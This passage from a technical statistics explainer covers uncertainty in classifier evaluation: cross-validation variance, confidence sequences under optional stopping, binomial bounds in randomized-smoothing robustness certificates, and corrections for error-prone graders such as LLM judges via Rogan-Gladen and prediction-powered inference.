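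The 90 scores are not independent, because each item is a test item once and a training item nine times. An unusual item can change the classifiers that score the other folds, and items in the same fold share a classifier. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write the variance of the average score in terms of three quantities: the variance of one score (a₁), the covariance of two scores in the same fold (a₂) and the covariance of two scores in different folds (a₃). With K folds,

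variance = [a₁ + (n/K − 1) · a₂ + (n − n/K) · a₃] / n

The binomial formula includes only a₁. With 90 items and ten folds, the covariances a₂ and a₃ are multiplied by 8 and 81, so even tiny covariances add up.

In their main example, Bates and colleagues simulated 90 items with 1,000 features, of which only four mattered, and trained a logistic regression that favors using few features. The ordinary variance estimate was too small by a factor of 2.65, and intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Treating the factor of 2.65 as the design effect of a single cluster of 90 items gives 1 + 89ρ = 2.65, so the correlation between any two scores is only about 0.019.

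The developer cannot simply estimate the covariances from the scores. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data. The problem is similar to that of a test with a single cluster, because one dataset provides only one observation of whatever its scores share.

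Bates and colleagues' remedy, nested cross-validation, measures the error of cross-validation directly:

1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the other nine, which gives an estimated error rate.
2. Train a classifier on all nine folds and measure its error rate on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two rates. Part of it comes from the error of cross-validation and part from the small size of the fold.
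4. Estimate the second part from the scatter of the scores in that fold, and subtract it.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and average the results.

The square root of the average, after a small adjustment for the amount of data, replaces the standard error. Bates and colleagues compared this method with ordinary cross-validation and with a single split, in which they trained on 80% of the data, tested on the rest and then retrained on everything. All the intervals aimed to miss the final classifier's error rate 10% of the time:

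| Data | Ordinary | Nested | Single split | Width of nested ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90 items, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 16% | 1.53 |
| Simulated, 100 items, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.23 |
| Crop records, 50 items | 14% | 8% | 35% | 1.21 |
| Crop records, 100 items | 12% | 9% | 19% | 1.52 |

The single split did badly on 50 crop records because it left only ten for testing. The average error rate there was 10.6%, and a classifier with that error rate makes no errors on ten items about a third of the time. When that happens, the normal approximation gives a far too optimistic interval, which an exact bound would avoid.

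Nested cross-validation needs about 1,000 times as many training runs as ordinary cross-validation, which is feasible for a small logistic regression but not for a large neural network. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) also shows that nested cross-validation intervals lose coverage on large datasets for flexible methods that improve slowly with more data, because the intervals' bias shrinks more slowly than their width. Ordinary cross-validation intervals improve when there are many items per feature. In Bates and colleagues' linear regression with 20 features, these ordinary intervals had poor coverage until there were about 400 items.

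Cross-validation also estimates something slightly different from the final classifier's error rate. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) restates the standard result that its expected value is the error rate of classifiers trained on the smaller training sets. With ten folds, each classifier is trained on only 90% of the data, so the estimate tends to be a little pessimistic. Bates and colleagues also found that it tracks a training method's average performance better than the performance of the particular classifier the method produced.

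Cross-validation does not solve the selection problem either. If a developer compares 20 versions by cross-validation and reports the best score, that score still tends to be too high because it is partly due to luck. A developer can get a guaranteed bound by setting aside a test set, using it once, and applying the exact binomial formula to the result, without retraining the classifier afterward.

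### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester can also select a lucky result with a single classifier by choosing when to stop. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is exactly 80%. The tester computes an ordinary 95% interval after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 trials, and stops to report a difference if the interval excludes 80%. Each interval has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding 80%, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 14%.

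If the checks were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.95^5 = 23%. It is lower because later checks include the earlier data. Under the normal approximation, it grows with the number of equally spaced checks:

| Checks | Chance of at least one false result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% |

The second row covers a common habit, in which a tester runs 500 trials, finds the result inconclusive and runs 500 more. This raises the risk of a false result to 8.3%. The risk approaches 100% as the number of checks grows, because the score will eventually be more than 1.96 standard errors from the true accuracy.

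The bound stays valid if testing stops for a reason unrelated to the score, such as a budget running out. If the tester wants to stop on good results, one solution is to plan the checks in advance and divide α among them. Five checks at 1% each keep the total risk at or below 5%. Because later checks reuse earlier trials, about 1.6% each is enough under the normal approximation. The tester then has to keep to the plan, and can't add trials after an inconclusive final check because the planned checks have already used all of α.

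### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence removes the need for a plan. It gives an interval after every trial, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true accuracy at once:

P(p lies in the interval at trial t, for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

With a confidence sequence, the tester can check the results at any time, stop for any reason, or continue after an inconclusive result, and the current interval is still valid. An ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed to be valid only for one sample size chosen in advance.

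Voráček describes two ways to build a confidence sequence for yes-or-no trials. One computes a randomized Clopper-Pearson interval only after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 trials and so on, and keeps the last interval between updates. The first interval gets α/2 of the risk, the second α/6, and the j-th α/(j(j + 1)). The shares of all possible updates add up to exactly α, so the test can go on indefinitely. With α = 0.05, the tenth update, at 512 trials, gets 0.05/110 = 0.045%. If the tester splits this evenly between the two ends, the interval is about 1.8 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

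The other construction uses an imaginary betting game. To test the claim that the accuracy is p, a bettor starts with one unit of money and divides all of it between "right" and "wrong" before each trial. A bet on "right" pays 1/p times the stake, and a bet on "wrong" pays 1/(1 − p) times. If the bettor puts a share q on "right", the expected wealth after the trial, as a multiple of the wealth before it, is

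p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1

If the claim is true, the game is fair and no strategy gains money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. If the wealth reaches 20, the tester rejects that value of p. The 95% interval consists of all the values not yet rejected.

To make money when the claim is false, the bettor needs a good guess at the real accuracy. Voráček uses q = (k + ½)/(t + 1), where k is the number right in the t trials so far. The added half keeps the bettor from staking everything on one outcome and going bankrupt. Since this bet doesn't depend on p, the same bets test every value of p, and the wealth after n trials with k right has a simple form:

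wealth(p) = B(k + ½, n − k + ½) / (π · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k))

Here B is the beta function, which standard software computes. For 18 correct out of 20, the wealth is below 20 for every p between 59.1% and 99.6%, so that is the interval. It is narrower only if earlier trials already ruled out some of those values.

The freedom to stop at any time costs width. For an observed accuracy of 90%:

| Trials | Clopper-Pearson interval | Betting interval | Width ratio |
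|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68.3% to 98.8% | 59.1% to 99.6% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 82.4% to 95.1% | 77.2% to 97.1% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.8% | 86.2% to 93.1% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% | 88.8% to 91.1% | 2.0 |

The betting interval's width is roughly proportional to √((ln(1/α) + ln t)/t), compared with √(ln(1/α)/t) for an ordinary interval, so the ratio between them keeps growing, but slowly. The method that updates at powers of two replaces ln t with ln ln t, and Voráček notes that no confidence sequence can do better than that in the long run. In practice the two methods perform similarly. Voráček ran both until the 99.9% interval was less than two percentage points wide, which took about 47,000 trials with betting and 49,000 with the other method. An earlier method that checks only at a few planned sample sizes needed about 95,000.

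Whether to accept the extra width of a confidence sequence depends on how much the tester knows in advance. If the aim is to show that accuracy is above 80%, a classifier that is 95% accurate typically passes after about 55 trials with the betting method, and one that is 82% accurate after about 5,900. A fixed test of about 1,540 trials would give the 82% classifier an even chance of passing, but the tester would have to know the accuracy beforehand to choose that size. If trials are easy to run, or the test size is already settled, an ordinary bound is the better choice because it is tighter. If each trial takes a lot of time or money and the accuracy is unknown, a confidence sequence lets the tester stop early, which can save thousands of trials when the classifier is excellent or terrible.

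Even with a valid interval, the observed accuracy tends to be too high when the tester stops because the results look good. A confidence sequence covers only one classifier, so a developer who follows 20 versions and stops when any of them looks good also has to divide α by 20.

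## Randomized smoothing: a binomial bound at each input

In randomized smoothing, the tester generates the trials and so can guarantee that they are independent and have the same success probability, which testers have to argue for in most other tests. The tester takes one input, such as a photograph, adds fresh random noise to it thousands of times, and counts how often the classifier gives the same answer. Because the tester fixes the number of noisy copies in advance and draws all the noise independently from one distribution, the count is binomial however complicated the classifier is. The tester can then use a lower bound on the probability of that answer to calculate how far an attacker would have to change the photograph to change the answer.

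### The smoothed classifier

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to see, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Many defenses that worked against known attacks failed against stronger ones. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) instead turn any classifier into a new one whose answer provably stays the same under every sufficiently small change.

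They call the original the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f chooses most often when the input x has random noise added:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest

ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change to the input is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A change of size 1.0 can alter one pixel value by its full range or 1,000 values by about 3% each. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 color image alters each value by about a third of one step on the usual 255-step scale.

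Suppose f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability p_A, which is above one half. Then g returns A at every input closer to x than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the normal distribution, equal to 1.28 at 90% and 2.33 at 99%. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 90%, the radius R is 0.64.

Moving the input by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if d is small compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues showed that a base classifier loses the most votes for A in such a move if it divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier the probability of A falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Since this is the worst case, the result needs no assumption about f. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger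 radius from p_A alone.

### From a count to a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it for each input in four steps:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on them, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to the guessed class.
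3. Compute the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A at α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return the guessed class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound).

Each noisy copy is a trial, and it counts as a success if the classifier assigns it the guessed class, whether or not that is the image's true label. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies match and σ is 0.5, the bound is 98.9% and the radius is 1.145. If the tester knew that p_A was exactly 99%, the radius would be 1.163, so at this count the uncertainty reduces the radius only slightly. For any one input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate.

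The second sample has to be fresh because the first was used to choose the class, just as the best of 20 classifiers needs a fresh test set. If two classes each get almost exactly half of the noisy copies, using one sample for both steps would raise the risk to nearly 0.2%, because either class could get a high count by chance. With separate samples, a wrong guess doesn't raise the risk. If the true shares are 60% and 40%, a sample of 100 puts the wrong class ahead about 2% of the time, but that class then gets about 40,000 of the 100,000 fresh copies and the procedure abstains.

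The formula above treats all the remaining copies as votes for a single rival. The general formula uses the probability p_B of the runner-up class:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A because the remaining copies usually went mostly to one class. When they don't, the certified radius can be much smaller than necessary. For example, if the top class has 45% and the runner-up has 20%, the simple formula certifies nothing, while the general one gives a radius of 0.36σ. In *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore bound the two probabilities separately. They warn that intervals for the class probabilities don't give a rigorous certificate by themselves if the top class and runner-up aren't known beforehand. Separate bounds also have to share α, though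 Voráček found the effect of sharing insignificant. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, bounding the runner-up separately raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 at σ = 1.

### How far a sample can reach

Even if every noisy copy gets the same class, the bound is only α^(1/n), as with any perfect score. The largest radius that the procedure can certify therefore depends on the number of samples:

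| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and 5σ takes 24 million, even for a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and so has an infinite true radius.

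The limit explains why published curves of certified accuracy fall suddenly to zero. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of images at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.5, and none at 2.0, because the limit for σ = 0.5 is 3.81 × 0.5, or about 1.9. (One of their tables lists 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, which is impossible with 100,000 samples. The figure belongs to σ = 1.) More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognize, so accuracy at radius zero fell from 57% with σ = 0.5 to 44% with σ = 1.

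Predicting the smoothed classifier's class takes far fewer noisy copies of the input than certifying a radius. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure draws n copies and compares the counts of the top two classes. It returns the top class if a two-sided binomial test rejects an even split between them at α = 0.001, and abstains otherwise. With 100 copies divided between two classes, the split has to be at least 67 to 33. With 10,000, about 5,165 to 4,835 is enough. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy was only four points lower with 100 copies than with 10,000 (65% against 69%), because most of the abstentions at 100 were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong anyway. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and a certificate took 110 seconds.

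### Errors across a test set

Cohen and colleagues' best-known result is a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. This is the share of test images for which the procedure returned the right class with a radius of at least 0.5. They ran it on 500 images, so about 245 passed. The uncertainty in this figure comes from several places:

| Source of uncertainty | Size |
|---|---|
| Noise drawn for one image | At most a 0.1% risk of a false certificate |
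| False certificates among the 500 images | At most 4 images, or 0.8 points, with 99.9% confidence |
| Choice of the 500 images | ±4.4 points at 95% confidence |

The risk at each image adds up over a test set. With 500 images, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as 0.5, and the chance of at least one as high as 39%. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the expected number can reach ten. The actual numbers are probably lower, because a certificate is false only if the smoothed classifier changes its answer within the stated radius, and the radius formula assumes the worst possible base classifier.

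The 0.1% is also a share of the inputs tried, which may far outnumber the certificates issued. If a weak classifier gets certificates for only 20 of 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates can still be close to ten, so the procedure does not guarantee that most of the 20 are true.

A user who needs every certificate to hold at once can divide α by the number of inputs. The effect is small, as it is with many candidate classifiers. For 500 images, α falls to 0.000002 and the largest possible radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

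The same problem arises at a single input if the classifier gives many answers, as when it labels every pixel of a street scene. For a million pixels, dividing α lowers the largest radius to 3.53σ. The division is valid even though the pixels share the same noisy images. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, SegCertify, that divides α less wastefully with the Holm correction. The strongest of m results has to pass at α/m, the next at α/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. The paper's own method also accounts for the attacker having to fool all the pixels with a single changed image. If the labels of different pixels depend mainly on different parts of the image, the attacker has to divide the allowed change among those parts.

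Cohen and colleagues call their 49% an "approximate certified accuracy" because it counts any false certificates as successes. They give a correction. If Y of m images pass, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

[Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) · ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α)

If 245 of 500 images are certified, with a 0.1% risk of error for each certificate and for the overall bound, the corrected lower bound on certified accuracy is 48.0%. "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reports that the correction made a negligible difference in an experiment, and leaves it out of the main results. The binomial formula gives a slightly higher bound. The chance of more than four false certificates among 500 images is below 0.1%, so with 99.9% confidence at least 241 of the 245 are true, or 48.2% of all images. Both calculations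 need separate noise for each image. Reusing one set of noise for all images saves time and keeps each certificate's risk at 0.1%, but many certificates may then fail together.

The choice of images matters much more. Cohen and colleagues took every 100th image of the validation set. If that is as good as a random draw, the 95% Wilson interval for certified accuracy on similar images runs from 44.6% to 53.4%. For a lower bound that covers both sources of error, the tester can start from the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for 245 of 500, which is 45.2%. This bounds the share of all such images that would pass, including false passes. Subtracting α and dividing by 1 − α corrects for the false passes and lowers the bound by only about 0.05 percentage points. Certifying more images narrows the interval far more than drawing more noise samples per image, so a tester with a fixed budget may do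 better with 10,000 samples on each of 5,000 images, provided the radius of interest is well below 3.2σ.

### Drawing fewer samples

At 110 seconds an image on one of the graphics processors that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take more than 1,500 hours. Much of that computation is unnecessary. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a normal approximation to the bound to derive how the certified radius shrinks as the number of samples falls. The exact bound shows the same pattern. If 90% of the noisy copies agree, 100,000 samples certify a radius of 1.26σ, and 1,000 samples certify 1.11σ, almost nine tenths as much.

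Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose the number of samples separately for each input. A small pilot sample gives a rough interval for p_A, and a precomputed table gives the smallest sample that keeps the expected loss of radius below a chosen limit. Inputs with a high p_A get more samples because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, where a small improvement in the bound adds a lot of radius. On ImageNet with σ = 1 and a limit of 0.05, this cut the time from 962 to 250 minutes. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for a fixed sample size that took the same total time.

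However, their algorithm includes the pilot copies in the final count and picks the top class from that same count. The pilot therefore affects both the sample size and the result, so the Clopper-Pearson guarantee no longer strictly holds. The effect is probably small when the pilot is small, and drawing a fresh sample for the final count would remove it.

Voráček keeps the guarantee by using confidence sequences, which stay valid whenever the tester stops. The question is usually whether an input is robust at one particular radius r, which means asking whether p_A is above Φ(r/σ). The tester draws noisy copies until the confidence sequence lies entirely above or below that value. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues checks only after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples, with a quarter of α for each check. Voráček compared the two on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.001:

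| Radius | Checks at four fixed sizes | Betting confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 samples | 531 samples |
| 1.25 | 3,593 samples | 2,169 samples |
| 2.0 | 4,623 samples | 2,130 samples |

These are averages over inputs. With a retrained model the savings were smaller, from 17% to 47%. Both methods need a small fraction of the usual 100,000 samples, because most inputs are far from the threshold. But the tester learns only whether the input passes at r, not how much further its radius extends. An input whose p_A is almost exactly at the threshold can take a practically unlimited number of samples, so a real system still needs a cap on the number of samples.

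Voráček's other improvement, the randomized Clopper-Pearson bound, raises the limit on the radius when all the copies agree. The bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n), where W is the random number between 0 and 1. At W = 0.5, its middle value, the largest radius with 100,000 samples rises only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. At W = 0.01 it is 4.07σ, and if W is below 0.001 the formula gives a bound of 100% and an infinite radius. This is valid because it happens only 0.1% of the time, which is the allowed error rate. But a user who sees an infinite radius can tell that it came from the random number, and should not rely on it.

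### Cheaper certificates with different guarantees

Some recent methods reduce computation further by not relying on the binomial count. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with an analytic calculation on the class probabilities, which cuts the computation per certificate almost tenfold. *RRISE* (2026) infers the radius with a surrogate estimator, because sampling at every input is too slow for systems that must answer quickly.

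Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a cheap test, such as whether the classifier's highest score is above a threshold, to decide whether to approve an input. They set the threshold on a calibration set of unlabelled images, so that the share of future inputs that the test approves although an attacker has changed the answer is at most α on average. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14 with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, they compared three options:

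| Method | Inputs certified | Classifier runs per image, including choosing the label |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 on average |

The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%, below the allowed 5%. In ordinary smoothing, the only randomness is the noise, so the guarantee holds for every input, however unusual. The faster test's guarantee is only an average over inputs like those in the calibration set. False approvals can be much more common in one category of images, and for a particular calibration set the average rate can exceed 5%. The faster test also requires the test data to resemble the inputs the system will meet, an assumption that ordinary smoothing avoids.

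### Discarded samples

The sample size in the bound has to include every noisy copy drawn. Some systems discard copies on which the base classifier is unsure and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that this can produce false certificates. If a system discards nine out of ten copies and the base classifier assigns 90% of the rest to class A, only 9% of all copies were both kept and assigned to A.

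Their simplest counterexample has one-dimensional inputs and σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy value only if it is below −1, where the label is 0, or above 1, where the label is 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the kept values, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.191. But the smoothed classifier's prediction changes at 0, only 0.1 away. As shares of all noisy values, including those the filter drops, label 0 gets 18.4% and label 1 gets 13.6%, and the general formula gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

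The binomial bound on the 57.6% is valid, but the proof of the radius needs a bound on a different quantity. The proof compares the probabilities of fixed events as the center of the noise moves, whereas the share of surviving copies with a given label also depends on how many copies survive, which changes with the input. Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside the claimed radii of AuditVotes, a released system that filters this way. Their correction leaves the classifier unchanged and computes Clopper-Pearson bounds from the number of copies that are both kept and given a particular label, out of all copies drawn. The usual formula remains valid if the set of values the filter keeps is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points.

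### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the stability of the answer, so the smoothed classifier can return the same wrong class everywhere within the radius. A small radius or an abstention is not evidence that the answer is unstable. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer at every input, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

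The certificate also applies to the ideal smoothed classifier g, but a user gets the output of a prediction procedure that estimates g by sampling and may abstain. An attacker who stays inside the radius can't change g's answer but can cause abstentions by moving the input to a point where the top two classes are almost tied.

*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes the guarantee as covering additive perturbations. Rotating or cropping a photograph changes so many pixel values that the result usually falls far outside the certified radius. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to systems that recognize copies of known images, such as re-uploaded banned pictures. They certify a radius of about 0.3 for changes to the uploaded image. For compression, cropping and rotation they report only test results,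 and some of their defended systems handled these transformations worse than they had without the defense.

The binomial assumptions hold only if the noise is fresh for every query and the base classifier behaves the same way on every call. Zargarbashi and colleagues specify fresh noise, which matters because an attacker who could predict the noise could choose an input to exploit it. For the second condition, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) gives the example of a function that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. All 100,100 samples would return 0, and the certificate would be false.

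The same work shows that ordinary computer arithmetic can break the guarantee even for a classifier that never changes. The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, but a computer rounds the sum of a pixel value and its noise, and the pattern of rounding can carry information about the original value. The clouds of noisy copies around two nearby inputs then overlap less than the theorem assumes, and a simple classifier that exploits this gets false certificates. Taking more samples does not help, because the count is still binomial and its bound is still valid. The error is in converting the probability to a radius, and the work proposes a modified sampling procedure that makes this conversion sound on real hardware.

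## Wrong labels, fallible graders and changed conditions

A binomial interval accounts only for random variation in which trials the tester drew. It doesn't account for a grader who marks right answers wrong, mistakes in the answer key, or test items that differ from the inputs the classifier will meet in use. These errors don't average out, so a larger test gives a narrower interval around the wrong value.

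Suppose a classifier is right 85.7% of the time, but the grader's mistakes lower its expected score to 80%. If it scores 80 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 71.1% to 86.7%, which still contains the true accuracy. If it scores 8,000 out of 10,000, the interval is 79.2% to 80.8%, and its upper end is almost five points below the true accuracy.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two rates describe a grader, whether a person or a program. Its sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it accepts a right answer, and its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The accepted answers are the right ones it recognizes plus the wrong ones it lets through:

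observed rate = p · Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

With Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.8, a perfect classifier scores 90% and one that is always wrong scores 20%. The score is too high when true accuracy is below 66.7% and too low when it is above. A 10-point difference in true accuracy between two classifiers becomes a 7-point difference in score.

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

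p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For an observed rate of 80%, this is 0.6/0.7, or 85.7%.

The tester doesn't know Se and Sp exactly, and has to estimate them by having people check some answers that the grader also marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models used as graders and include this extra uncertainty. With r for the observed rate, n for the number of graded answers, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of right and wrong answers that people checked, the variance of the corrected accuracy is

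[ r(1 − r)/n + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the grader marks 1,000 answers, and people and the grader both mark another 200 drawn at random, of which 171 are right and 29 wrong. The raw score has a 95% margin of 2.5 points. Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 = 0.7 widens the margin to 3.5 points, which would be correct if Se and Sp were known. Including the uncertainty in Se and Sp widens it to 7.2 points. Even if the grader marked an unlimited number of answers, the margin would only fall to 6.3 points, because Se and Sp would still be estimated from the 200 answers that people checked.

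Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary right and wrong marks to each estimate, as the Agresti-Coull interval does. They simulated a grader with Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.7 at 21 true accuracies from 0 to 100%. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the point where the grader's two kinds of mistake cancel out. The corrected intervals had close to 95% coverage at all 21 accuracies.

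If the answers come in clusters, a bootstrap can also account for the grader's errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, the grader had a sensitivity (Se) of 61/70 and a specificity (Sp) of 91/94. The bootstrap resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values of Se and Sp from binomial distributions and applying the correction.

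### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the 200 human marks only to estimate the grader's error rates. But those marks also measure the classifier's accuracy directly. The classifier got 171 of the 200 right, or 85.5%, with a margin of 4.9 points, which gives a narrower interval than the correction does. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the marks for both purposes. It takes the grader's score on the large set and adds the human score minus the grader's score on the small set. If the grader accepts 80% of the 1,000 answers and 81% of the 200, the PPI estimate is 80 + (85.5 − 81) = 84.5%.

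A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human score and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the grader's two scores:

estimate = human score + λ · (grader's score on the large set − grader's score on the small set)

The better the grader tracks the human marks, the larger λ should be. In the example, the best λ is about 0.45, which gives 85.5 − 0.45 = 85.05%.

| Method | 95% margin |
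|---|---|
| Raw grader score (centered on the wrong value) | 2.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 7.2 points |
| PPI | 5.2 points |
| 200 human marks alone | 4.9 points |
| PPI++ | 4.0 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ for right-or-wrong marks. They also compared the methods on three datasets of Chatbot Arena votes, each with 414 to 494 comparisons, using human marks for a tenth of them. Nominal 90% intervals from the graders' raw scores had coverage as low as 0%. PPI++ had close to 90% coverage with intervals 27 to 30 points wide, while Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. An ordinary 90% interval from the 40 to 50 human marks alone would be only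 about 23 to 26 points wide, so the graders seem to have added no precision.

How much a grader can add depends on its correlation ρ with the human marks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses this formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample size = human marks / [1 − ρ² · (1 − human marks / all answers)]

In the example ρ² is 0.375, so the 200 human marks give about as much precision as 291 would without the grader. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

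Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when a grader's own answers serve as the key and the grader is no more accurate than the classifier under test, no unbiased method can improve the accuracy estimate more than doubling the number of human marks would. This limits how much human marking such graders can replace for the newest language models, since the available graders may be weaker than the model under test.

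PPI++ can also make the estimate worse when there are few human marks, because it has to estimate λ from them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that for normally distributed data it improves on human marks alone only if ρ is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human marks. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 marks and 0.07 for 200. The usual version also produces intervals that are too narrow, because it uses the same marks to choose λ and to estimate the variance. In one experiment with 20 marks, its coverage was 87%, below that of the ordinary interval. Choosing λ on one half of the marks and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves, largely fixes this. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human marks and recommends at least 30.

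The answers that people mark must be a random sample of all the answers. Nobody may have used them to tune the grader's instructions, because the grader will then look better on them than it is on the rest. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes versions of the method for testers who send people the answers on which the grader is least certain. These versions need weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

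### When a correction fails

PPI assumes that the human-checked answers resemble the unchecked ones, including in the share that are right. Rogan-Gladen needs only Se and Sp to stay the same, so it still works if people checked an old batch with a different share of right answers. In simulations for *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Rogan-Gladen's bias stayed below 0.7 points when that share changed, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points.

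But Se and Sp often change from one classifier to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the grader, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. With a single estimate of Se and Sp for both models, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. Separate estimates for each model gave an interval more than 110 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that just missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting Se and Sp for each model, and weakening the claim if they are poor or differ.

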